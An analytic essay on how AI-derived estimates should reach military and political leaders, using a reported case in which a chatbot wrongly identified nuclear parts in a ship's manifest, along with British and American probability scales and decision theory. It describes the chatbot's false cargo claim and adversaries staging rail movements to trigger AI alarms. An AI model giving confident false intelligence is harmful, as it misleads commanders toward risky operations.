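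The report's familiar format probably did more harm than any particular wording. Schuler writes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers have some reason to trust a standard report because a trained person normally has to work to produce one. When a chatbot does most of that work, the format is weaker evidence that anyone has checked the contents. The mention of both open sources and signals intelligence may also have misled readers if they took it to mean that two sources had independently confirmed the cargo. No published account suggests that the intercepts mentioned nuclear parts.

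The officers who received the report also had reasons to find it plausible. American forces were at war with Iran, and such shipments do happen. Brittiney V (2026), in the Substack post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, cites a Wall Street Journal account of Americans boarding a ship in the Indian Ocean in December 2025 and seizing Chinese-made parts that officials believed were bound for Iran's missile programme. That case made such a shipment more plausible in general, so a reader who remembered it would have been right to take the new report seriously. But it was hardly evidence about this particular ship.

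### From cargo to hostile purpose

The phrase "parts for a nuclear weapons programme" combines a claim about what the objects are with a judgement about what someone intends to do with them. Correctly identifying the parts would not have shown who had ordered them, whether the shipping company knew what they were, or whether the Chinese government was involved. A commander deciding whether to confront China would want separate answers to these questions.

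This makes the episode hard to use as evidence about whether AI systems should estimate intent. As far as anyone has reported, nobody asked the chatbot what China intended or how likely an attack was. A rule against AI systems estimating an adversary's intent might not have applied to the analyst's question. The chatbot would still have answered a question about cargo, and people would have inferred the hostile purpose themselves.

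Cargo is also easier to check than intent, because what a ship carries is a settled fact. Boarding the ship would have been one way to find out, which may be part of its appeal to an unsure commander, but it risked more harm than reading the manifest, which someone could have done first. At 32%, boarding would be worthwhile only if stopping a real shipment did more than about twice as much good as a needless boarding did harm. A commander could believe that about nuclear parts in wartime, but should still have wanted the manifest checked first.

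### The AI Acceleration Strategy

In January 2026, a few months before the episode, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy to make the American military "AI-first". Schuler describes plans for AI to support decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another initiative was meant to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. The strategy would put leading AI models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military personnel, at all classification levels, according to a memo announcing it that The Jerusalem Post quotes.

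The Pentagon's principles already required its AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and its staff to exercise appropriate judgement. But CNN found that different organisations used different tools and safety procedures, and had no single standard for verifying AI output. An analyst in an organisation committed to traceable AI could still send out a report whose main claim readers could not trace. American analysts also had separate standards for expressing uncertainty, but an analyst who has not noticed an error has no particular reason to express uncertainty about the affected claim.

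The number of users makes this gap more serious. If one in a thousand of those three million people asked a question like the analyst's each month, and 1% of the answers wrongly identified something alarming, there would be 30 false alarms a month. The real rates are unknown, and most false alarms would probably go no further, but commanders would still need a way to sort them that did not depend on each analyst noticing the mistake. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

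The strategy may not have caused this error. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) recounts that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to put their technology on its classified networks. The analyst may have used an older system, and nobody has shown that the strategy prompted the question. American analysts also misjudged Iraq's weapons two decades earlier, without chatbots. A fairer criticism is that the Pentagon encouraged millions of people to use AI before it had a common way to check the results.

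Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, made much the same criticism. In a letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, they asked for inspectors general to investigate with unrestricted access, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked about any other significant undisclosed failures in AI-assisted targeting. Their letter does not independently confirm CNN's account, because it relied on public reports and referred only to a "potential AI-hallucination".

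China's reaction was milder than one might expect. Feng's article in the state-run Global Times, published two days after CNN's, quotes Chinese experts but no government official. One expert, Shen Yi of Fudan University, argued that the two countries could cooperate, without sharing algorithms or military models, to keep technical failures from becoming security crises. Beijing may have had a reason to stay calm, since Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September.

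### Which rule would have stopped the report?

A ban on reports containing conclusions from AI would have stopped this false report, if the analyst had obeyed it. But if a chatbot later found a real shipment among thousands of manifests that no analyst had time to read, the ban would block that report too. The ban could also encourage analysts to hide their use of AI.

A second case in the senators' letter shows the danger of blocking too much. An American missile strike in late February hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The senators described an AI targeting platform that relied on outdated data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, instead says investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its computer systems did not communicate with each other. A correct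 warning needed to reach people faster, and rules that slow every report would make such failures more likely.

A stated probability would have been a weaker safeguard than a ban. If the report had given the claim a 32% chance of being true, someone would probably have asked what the other possibilities were. But a chatbot that misidentifies a part may also assign too high a probability to its answer, and an analyst who believes it may copy "95%" into the report, making the error more persuasive. A probability would have helped only if someone had measured how often the chatbot was wrong on similar manifests.

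If the report had been labelled as AI-assisted, officers would have known early on what they learned only just before the boarding. That might well have prompted the same check before any aircraft took off. But the label would become less useful if the strategy succeeded and nearly every report carried it. Readers also need to know what the AI did, since correcting grammar is very different from identifying nuclear parts. "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest, and no specialist has checked it" would have been much more useful than "produced with AI".

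The most reliable rule would have required a second source for the cargo before anyone prepared to board. In the Global Times article, Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends this as a traditional discipline of intelligence work. Suppose an independent check supports the nuclear claim in 90% of cases where the claim is true and in 5% where it is false. The 32% estimate would rise to about 90% if the check supported the claim and fall to about 5% if it did not. Either result would make the decision much easier.

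As with Petrov's satellite, the check has to be independent of the first source. A second chatbot reading the same manifest could easily make the same mistake. A nuclear specialist would be better but could not detect a false manifest. That would take other evidence, such as photographs of the loading or information about the buyer.

American forces could have kept following the ship and preparing a boarding party while someone checked the report. A ship might reach port or transfer its cargo before the check was finished, but a cargo ship making 15 knots covers only 90 nautical miles in six hours. The senators wanted standards to ensure that no intelligence report contains errors generated by AI, which no standard can do. Requiring a second source before a boarding is more realistic. Some false reports would still get through, but no single one would be enough to launch an operation.

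## Rules and formats for passing AI estimates to leaders

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned a study of how analysts should present AI-derived intelligence to leaders. Hughes, Carter and colleagues at CETaS, the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute, published it as *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024). The work began almost three years before a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship reached American officers in a standard report.

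### What senior officials would accept from AI

The researchers interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, some of them in focus groups. In January 2024 they also ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials from across the British government. In an election security scenario, the officials had to decide what to do with the output of a fictional machine-learning classifier.

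The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used the classifier's output to start an investigation or decide where to look next, but they wanted additional support from sources a person could interpret before taking high-stakes action. This fits the logic of action thresholds, since a weak estimate can justify looking harder when doing so has little downside.

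An estimate of intent is closer to the kind of output the officials distrusted. A system identifies an event when it counts troop trains near a border, and explains that event when it concludes that the trains are there for an attack. If the officials reacted the same way in a military crisis, they would accept the count and doubt the estimated 4.5% chance of attack.

The exercise measured what officials were willing to trust, which may differ from what they should trust. It involved one small group, and the researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know they are being observed. The officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence, but the exercise can't show how much of this scrutiny was due to the word "AI" and how much to the unfamiliar scenario.

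Participants' knowledge of AI also varied widely. Officials with technical expertise led the conversation, which shut the others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." A head of government could be in the same position in a real crisis.

Leaders can also trust AI too much. Hughes and colleagues describe how an early AI report of an imminent attack could anchor leaders, so that they keep worrying after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. The researchers also warn that refusing to use AI could cause strategic warning to fail, because analysts can no longer read all the data they collect.

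### Reducing technical measures to one rating

Leaders have little time, and some struggle with statistics. Britain's Covid inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had trouble understanding key terms and graphs during the pandemic. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose simplifying the technical information at each step on its way up:

1. The analyst receives detailed measures of the AI system, such as its error rates, along with information about its training data and origin.
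2. The analyst reduces these to two measures: how accurate the system is, and how consistent it has been in the past.
3. The analyst combines the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating.
4. That rating helps the analyst choose the probability phrase and the confidence rating that appear in the final report.

Leaders who want more detail could ask for a technical annex. Before a major decision that depends on AI, they could also attend a short, optional expert briefing.

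The proposal would make reports easier to read, but accuracy is a misleading measure for rare events. The alarm system in the earlier example is right in about 98% of weeks, including the quiet weeks when it correctly raises no alarm. A system that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of weeks, so an analyst who compared the two by accuracy would prefer the useless one. A leader who heard that an alarm came from a system with "98% accuracy" might well think the chance of war was 98% when it was actually 4.5%.

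A leader who doesn't know that the base rate matters won't ask for it, so offering more detail on request would not prevent this mistake. The base rate should be on the first page, and the origin of the training data can usually go in the annex.

Past consistency can mislead too. A system that labels every build-up an exercise will look consistent until it misses a war, as Israeli Military Intelligence did in October 1973. A system's performance can also decline as conditions diverge from its training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time, so any rating needs to include the date it was made.

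The expert briefings would suit a crisis that builds over days, but they would not help someone in Petrov's position, with a few minutes to judge an alarm. Such a person needs training beforehand and a display whose format never changes.

### What governments have adopted since

Hughes and colleagues wanted Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) to write guidance on how to express the uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence and when to tell leaders that analysts had used AI. PHIA sets standards for British analysts, and the government created it after the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons. In March 2025, eleven months after the study, PHIA published guidance on uncertainty and a set of general analytical standards. Neither document mentions AI, though the government may have unpublished guidance on it.

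The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a public directive also known as ICD 505, requires US intelligence agencies to tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. A watermark would meet this requirement. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect their sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they reach with AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. Agencies must also list their AI models in a central registry.

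Such a notice need not tell a reader what the AI did. Participants in the CETaS study generally thought that leaders seldom needed to know more than that AI had been used, since the analyst is responsible for checking its output. That seems right when AI has played a minor part. But if the AI's inference is the main evidence for war, leaders should know that, because an error in it would invalidate the whole assessment.

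The American rule also does not cover free public chatbots that staff use lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could ask one to interpret a foreign minister's speech, and this directive would not require a label for the reader. A separate standard from December 2024 may partly close this gap. Federal News Network reports that it sets out how intelligence agencies should cite open-source and commercial information, including services that use AI.

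### The British and American probability scales

Britain and the United States both give analysts a fixed set of phrases for expressing probability, much as Sherman Kent had wanted. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the British scale, the Probability Yardstick. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive known as ICD 203, contains the American one. FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement for ICD 203.

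| British phrase | Range | American phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
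| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The American and British scales differ enough to confuse allies who share reports. A 42% chance of attack is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale also has no phrase for exactly 50%, which may discourage analysts from saying "50-50" when they mean they don't know.

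British analysts, like American ones, state their confidence separately from the probability. They rate it as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or volatile the situation is. They also state what is causing the remaining uncertainty and, where possible, what would reduce it. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, which should prevent some of the confusion between the two. Even so, the National Intelligence University notes that American agencies differ in how they define and use confidence levels.

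The broad band at the bottom of each scale can also hide a sharp rise in risk. Suppose that on Monday an AI advisor puts the chance of attack this week at 0.1%, and on Tuesday an alarm raises it to 4.5%. The risk is 45 times as high and has passed the 3% threshold for an alert in the earlier example. A British analyst would write "remote chance" on both days. An American analyst would probably write "remote" on both days too, although the American scale starts at 1% and has no phrase for 0.1%. A rise from 10% to 45% multiplies the risk by only 4.5, yet it would move the British wording up two steps, from "highly unlikely" to "realistic possibility".

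The rules on reporting changes don't fully solve this. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, but it doesn't require them to mention unchanged judgements in daily crisis reports. An analyst who wrote "remote" on both Monday and Tuesday could sincerely think nothing needed explaining.

The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the phrase. Listing the ranges in an appendix is not enough, because readers often ignore a separate key. For small chances, a frequency such as "about 1 in 22, up from 1 in 1,000" makes the change hard to miss.

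PHIA avoids numbers because they can make a judgement look more precise than it is, and because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. The first reason also applies to AI advisors, since one can calculate 4.5% from a guessed base rate. The second is weaker when the estimate is calculated. Replacing the result with "remote chance" hides the guessed base rate, so nobody can question it. Giving a range and stating the base rate would address the false precision more directly.

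### Who decides, and what AI may tell them

Governments have agreed that a human, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed this principle in November 2024. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links their position to section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025, which Congress passed that December.

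Section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The main clause also covers how the weapons function and the checks that an order is genuine. The section is titled a "sense of Congress", according to the database entry AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which makes it closer to a declaration than to a ban with penalties.

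In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft act with a firmer rule, which would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

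These rules all govern who decides, not what an AI system may tell that person about the chance of an attack. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, says the policy allows AI in early warning.

In the earlier calculation for 1983, the chance of attack came out at 9% with low starting odds and 99% with a frightened leader's odds. Suppose an AI advisor used the higher odds without saying so and showed a president "99%". If the president then ordered a launch, it would comply with the principle of human control, because a human would have made the decision and performed every required action. Yet an assumption inside the software would have largely determined the launch.

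Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a similar point about conventional weapons in their memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They explain that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy, 3000.09, covers weapons that select or attack targets but not software that analyses intelligence or ranks a commander's options. Such software has largely framed the decision by the time a human sees it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive, name a person who is accountable for each use of AI in recommending lethal force, and keep readable records of the system's reasoning. The records would be very useful to investigators afterwards, but a commander with four minutes to decide would have no time to read them.

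In nuclear warning, the hardest part is likely to be working out the purpose of a launch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, thinks AI could help rule out false alarms by comparing a heat signature with those of known missiles, or by spotting a faulty sensor. But deciding whether a real launch is a threat takes political and military context that the system may lack, and its assessment could sway leaders without showing them what it had left out. Checking sensors might have helped in 1983, but not in 1995, when the Norwegian rocket launch was real.

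The intelligence directives come closer to governing what AI may report. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong, so an American analyst could hardly withhold an estimate of intent for that reason alone. ODNI also wants agencies to design AI systems, where relevant, so that their staff can follow the analytic standards. But these directives bind intelligence agencies, so they may not cover a warning display in a military command centre, even though the people who read it have the least time to question it.

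The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard could be a rule about the format of advice, for example that any AI-derived probability of attack given to a leader must include its base rate and the evidence behind it. A government could adopt this rule on its own, without verifying what its rivals do.

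The Senate committee's draft would help to test such advice by creating a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are far more common than wars, so the repository could reveal bad advice sooner. But the draft would assign the testing of military AI to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### A sample report

The report below uses the numbers from the earlier example, in which a neighbouring state masses troops and calls it an exercise. The shares for the two peaceful explanations are invented.

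| Item | What the leader reads |
|---|---|
| Judgement | There is about a 4.5% chance (1 in 22) that the neighbour will attack within seven days. On the standard scale, this is a "remote chance". |
| Change | Yesterday's estimate was 0.1% (1 in 1,000). A single new alarm caused the 45-fold rise. |
| Base rate | Attacks come in about 1 of every 1,000 comparable weeks. If the true rate is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500, the chance of attack is between 2% and 9%. |
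| Evidence | The alarm followed unusual rail traffic near the border. The system detects 95% of real preparations, and also raises an alarm in 2% of quiet weeks. |
| Other explanations | An exercise, as the neighbour claims (about 75%), or a show of force to win concessions (about 20%). An analyst judged these shares. |
| Confidence | Low. Few past crises resemble this one, so the base rate is uncertain. |
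| Source | An AI advisor inferred possible attack preparations from satellite images and calculated the 4.5%. An analyst confirmed that the trains are there. No second source supports the inference. |
| What would change the estimate | An alarm from an equally good system using different data would raise it to about 69%. If that system is working and stays silent, it would fall to about 0.2%. |
| Assumption | Our forces stay at their present readiness. Analysts have not yet estimated how the neighbour would react to a visible alert. |

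Most of these items follow existing standards. PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025) call for each judgement to contain a hypothesis, a probability phrase and a time frame, so that events can prove it wrong. ODNI wants analysts to discuss other explanations, especially when an unlikely event would do great harm, and to name the signs that would change their view. The main additions are the numbers, the base rate and the AI's exact role.

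The item on what would change the estimate may be the most useful, because it shows the leader what to ask for next. The 0.2% figure applies only if the second system is switched on, which Israel's leaders failed to check in 1973.

The report includes no recommendation. Whether 4.5% justifies an alert depends on the alert's drawbacks and what it would prevent, and the leader's military and diplomatic advisers should estimate those separately. If the same people produced both estimates, they might be tempted to adjust the probability to suit the response they favoured.

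A leader could read the whole report in a minute or two. When there is less time, a shorter version should keep the items most likely to prevent a disastrous misreading: "Attack this week: 4.5%, up from 0.1%. One AI alarm, unconfirmed. Probably an exercise. Second system reports in 20 minutes."

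## The arguments for reporting and for withholding

The sample report assumes that a leader is better off knowing about a 4.5% chance of attack. A theorem supports this for a rational person who faces no opponent. The statistician I. J. Good gave its best-known proof in 1967. Most arguments for withholding are, in effect, claims that leaders in real crises violate one of the theorem's assumptions.

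### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

A leader has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world s, which is either "an attack is coming" or "no attack is coming". Let u(a, s) be the value of the outcome. Without further evidence, the best the leader can expect is

max over a of Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

A leader who sees some evidence e before choosing can expect

Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)].

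Seeing the evidence e cannot lower the expected value of the leader's decision. The leader could ignore e and act as before, which would leave the expected value unchanged, and choosing the best action for each possible e does at least as well.

In the earlier example, a base rate of 0.1% is too low to justify an alert, so a leader without the alarm system never orders one. Over 100,000 weeks, a leader who goes on alert at every alarm prevents 95 × 30 = 2,850 units of harm and wastes 1,998, a net gain of 852, even though almost all the alarms are false.

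The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem about comparing two sources. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that if one source is a noisy version of another, no Bayesian decision-maker will prefer the noisy one, whatever their starting beliefs and losses. In a warning, "remote chance" is a noisy version of "4.5%", because anyone can derive the phrase from the number, but the exact value is lost. A screen that hides every estimate below 50% is also a noisy version of one that shows them all.

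*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the result to uncertain evidence expressed as likelihood ratios, which is how the alarm entered the calculation. But the result still depends heavily on its other assumptions, and Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

### What a leader infers from silence

Withholding an estimate usually affects what the leader believes. In late 1941 American listening stations lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, and analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines issued reports such as "No indications of any movement any Fleet units". David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, think the analysts may have meant to give no assessment at all, in which case their wording was misleading. A leader who knows that an AI advisor is running and hears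 nothing from it will probably also conclude that things are calm. If the advisor withholds every estimate below 50%, the leader can't tell from its silence whether the estimate is 0.005% or 45%.

Setting a cut-off also means making a value judgement for the leader. A 50% cut-off makes sense only if a needless alert would do as much harm as a justified one would prevent. Blum and Paté-Cornell avoid this problem by assuming that the analyst knows and has adopted the leader's preferences. But when they searched the papers of senior American officials from 1941, they could not find how those officials had weighed a false alert against a missed attack, so they had to supply the figures themselves. A software designer working years before a crisis would know even less about the leader's preferences.

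Withholding estimates also keeps reassuring ones from leaders. A 4.5% chance of attack means a 95.5% chance of no attack, which may be what a frightened leader most needs to hear. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. If such a tool indicated that an alarm was probably false, keeping that estimate from the leader would be hard to defend.

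### Leaders who use a good estimate badly

Good's proof assumes that the leader updates correctly and then picks the best action. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more information can hurt someone who follows a different rule if and only if the rule's expected loss is not a concave function of the probabilities. In the example, the alarm system replaces a 0.1% estimate with 4.5% in a few weeks and nearly zero in all the others. This does harm if the leader behaves sensibly at 0.1% and badly enough at 4.5%.

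At an estimate of 4.5%, an alert has an expected gain of about 0.4 units. If a needless war does 100 units of harm, a first strike has an expected loss of about 95. Reporting would then do more harm than good if more than about 1 leader in 240 reacted to the estimate with a first strike. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even a rational person who is unsure they will update correctly can have good reason to refuse free information.

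This argument is serious, but the 1 in 240 figure includes only leaders who would strike because of the report. A leader who would start a war over a 4.5% chance might well start one without the report, over a photograph of troop trains. The experiments on officials also gave no sign that numbers make people bolder, though they could not have detected such a rare disaster. And Neth's argument supports a leader's choice not to see an estimate much more strongly than an official's choice to hide one.

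Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that today's AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information. Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full. Participants were asked to imagine a ground war with Iran that the US could win, but that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no more American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million. When participants saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear option rose to 40%.

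The participants saw explicit death tolls, so Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information is not enough to ensure good judgement. That seems right, but the experiment surveyed the public and varied the options and the number of deaths, not the probability of an attack. Its results are a better argument against listing strike options next to an intent estimate than against giving the estimate. Slovic and Lin call for institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their worst impulses.

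They also describe a hypothetical exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move and a worried official interprets the movement as a threat. The system reports the evidence without a probability. An estimate with a base rate might have calmed the official.

Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, fears that AI will make leaders overconfident in a nuclear crisis, for example by persuading them that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. Calabria adds that a more capable system may make fewer routine errors but mislead more convincingly. These concerns are a strong reason to be suspicious of an AI estimate that a first strike would succeed. But a low estimate of the enemy's intent to attack would usually weaken the case for striking.

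AI advice might also improve a leader's judgement. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which experts responded to an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts wanted to know how a hypothetical AI assistant worked and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, rather than defer to it. These checks would have slowed them down. One participant compared having the AI in the room to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could counter groupthink by challenging assumptions, or worsen it if everyone treats the machine as all-knowing. Because their evidence comes from one workshop, it shows possible effects but not how often they would occur.

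### An untested advisor and false signs

Another objection is that nobody knows how good the advisor is. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that language models merely predict the next symbol and do not seek the truth, and that people already tend to defer to computer outputs. Their warning about deference is sound. But a leader needs probabilities that match outcomes, and AI systems have done well in forecasting contests even though it is unsettled whether they understand anything. A stronger objection is that they have no similar record of forecasting decisions to go to war.

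A leader can allow for an advisor's poor record by discounting its estimate. If the alarm system is equally likely to work as described or to go off at random in 2% of weeks, an alarm should raise the chance of attack to about 2.4% instead of 4.5%. That is below the 3% threshold for an alert, but it is still 24 times the base rate and a good reason to investigate further.

Discounting gets harder when the leader can't settle on one probability. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that, under plausible theories of how people with imprecise beliefs should choose, Good's theorem does not hold for someone whose probability is a range, such as 2% to 9%. This is another reason to give a best estimate alongside the range.

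Deliberate deception can do more damage. Suppose an adversary starts staging rail movements that set off the alarm in a further 3% of quiet weeks. The chance of attack after an alarm is then 1.9%, but a leader who doesn't know about the staging will still think it is 4.5% and go on alert every time. Over 100,000 weeks, the gain of 852 becomes a loss of 2,145. The adversary may want these repeated alerts, since a tired army is easier to surprise.

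Withholding the estimate would prevent those alerts, but it would also make deception easier. An adversary that knows the leader sees no estimate below 50% only has to keep the estimate at 49%. Human advisers can be deceived too, as Israel's enemies were in 1967 and Israel was in 1973. Chivvis and Kavanagh imagine a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could create public pressure for a tougher response even after officials had proved it false. No rule about the advisor's estimates would keep a leader from seeing that video. Analysts could better guard against deception by tracking how often alerts occur. In this example, the rate rises from about one week in 50 to one in 20, which should prompt someone to ask why.

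### Growing used to unlikely wars

Some critics worry more about years of alarming estimates than about a single wrong one. Generative AI can produce detailed escalation scenarios faster than a planning staff can read them. Officers who keep seeing nuclear exchanges in these scenarios may come to think of them as normal and write them into their plans. The models may make this worse because they learn from books about war, which cover escalation much more than they cover crises that didn't escalate.

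This argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on reasoning and invented scenarios, not on measurements of officials who have used such tools for years. It also applies much more to vivid stories than to calibrated probabilities. An officer who reads a story about a nuclear exchange doesn't learn how likely one is, as they would from a weekly figure of 1 in 20,000. But after 50 weeks of tiny probabilities, a leader may stop reading them.

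### When the opponent knows what the leader knows

Good's theorem applies to one person making a decision without an opponent. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points out that in some games, extra information hurts the player who has it. For instance, when moving first is an advantage, the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move.

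Suppose two states both want to land troops on an empty island. If only one lands, it gains 3 and the other loses 1. If both land, they fight and each loses 10. If our state can see the rival's landing before it decides, and the rival knows this, the rival lands. Our state then stays away, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. If neither can see the other, there is an equilibrium in which each lands with a probability of one in four, and our state's expected loss is only 0.25. Seeing the rival's move therefore makes our state easier to coerce, but when neither state can see the other, there is a 1 in 16 chance of a fight that neither wants.

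Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, recounts a traditional defence of the theorem, that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Here the cost comes from the rival's knowledge that our state can see. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, similarly finds that free information can have negative value in games, but that relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can restore its value. (Something is common knowledge if both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.)

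This makes the game argument a poor reason for hiding an estimate from one's own leader. The rival reacts to what it believes the leader knows, so if an official secretly withholds the estimate, the rival's beliefs stay the same and the leader loses the information. Withholding could help only if the rival could see and trust that the leader was uninformed, and few governments would want to advertise that. An advisor known for detecting attack preparations may also prevent an attack, because a rival is less tempted to try a surprise that will probably fail.

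### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described a more dangerous interaction in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But because there is an advantage in shooting first, the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because the householder looks frightened enough to fire. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

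Two states can frighten each other in the same way. Suppose each state loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 50 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if there is peace. Striking first is then better only if the chance that the rival will strike is above 50%. State A and State B each put that chance at 4.5%, so neither has reason to attack. State A goes on alert as a precaution. State B's advisor treats an alert as five times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't, so its estimate rises to 19%. State B goes on alert, and State A's estimate rises to 19% too. State A raises its readiness again, and State B's estimate reaches 54%, which is high enough to make striking first the better choice.

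Each advisor has applied Bayes' rule with the wrong likelihood ratio. State B would probably have responded to State A's alert whether or not it was planning an attack, so its response was almost no evidence of its intent. An advisor can avoid this mistake only if it knows which of its own side's recent actions the rival could see. Dennis Phua, in the RSIS commentary, makes the same point about people, who may react to responses that their own precautions caused.

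An adversary's use of AI can also make its intent harder to judge. Chivvis and Kavanagh found that their experts struggled to interpret Chinese moves when they could not tell whether a person or a machine was responsible. They also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. An advisor that lists other explanations for an adversary's action should therefore include a malfunction.

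### The risk that an alert provokes an attack

The earlier threshold formula leaves out provocation. Let q be the chance that an alert provokes an attack that was not otherwise coming, and D the damage such an attack would do. An alert is worthwhile only if

pL > (1 − p)(C + qD).

With p = 4.5%, L = 30 and C = 1, and no risk of provocation, the left side is 1.35 and the right side about 0.96, so the alert is justified. If q is 1% and D is 100, the right side doubles to 1.91 and the alert is no longer justified. With D at 100, the alert stops being justified once q exceeds about 0.4%, or 1 in 240. This threshold matches the figure for reckless leaders because the arithmetic is nearly the same. A war that does 100 units of harm outweighs a gain of 0.4 unless the war is very unlikely.

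Nobody can measure q to within half a percentage point, so a leader given an estimate of 4.5% often won't know whether a visible alert is wise. The formula is a reason to choose a less visible response rather than to withhold the estimate, because q depends on the response, not on what the leader knows. A leader can read the estimate without the adversary noticing.

Phua distinguishes several kinds of response, including internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible movements and alliance commitments. The table gives invented values for each, with D at 100 throughout. The threshold is the value of p at which the two sides of the formula are equal.

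| Response | L | C | q | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal alert: staff stay at their desks, and analysts request more intelligence | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1% |
| Reversible readiness: crews prepare inside their bases | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Visible alert: aircraft disperse | 30 | 1 | 1% | 6% |
| Alliance commitment: allied troops deploy | 40 | 3 | 3% | 13% |

A leader given an estimate of 4.5% should take the first two measures and hold off on the others. Without the estimate, the leader would have no reason to take any of them.

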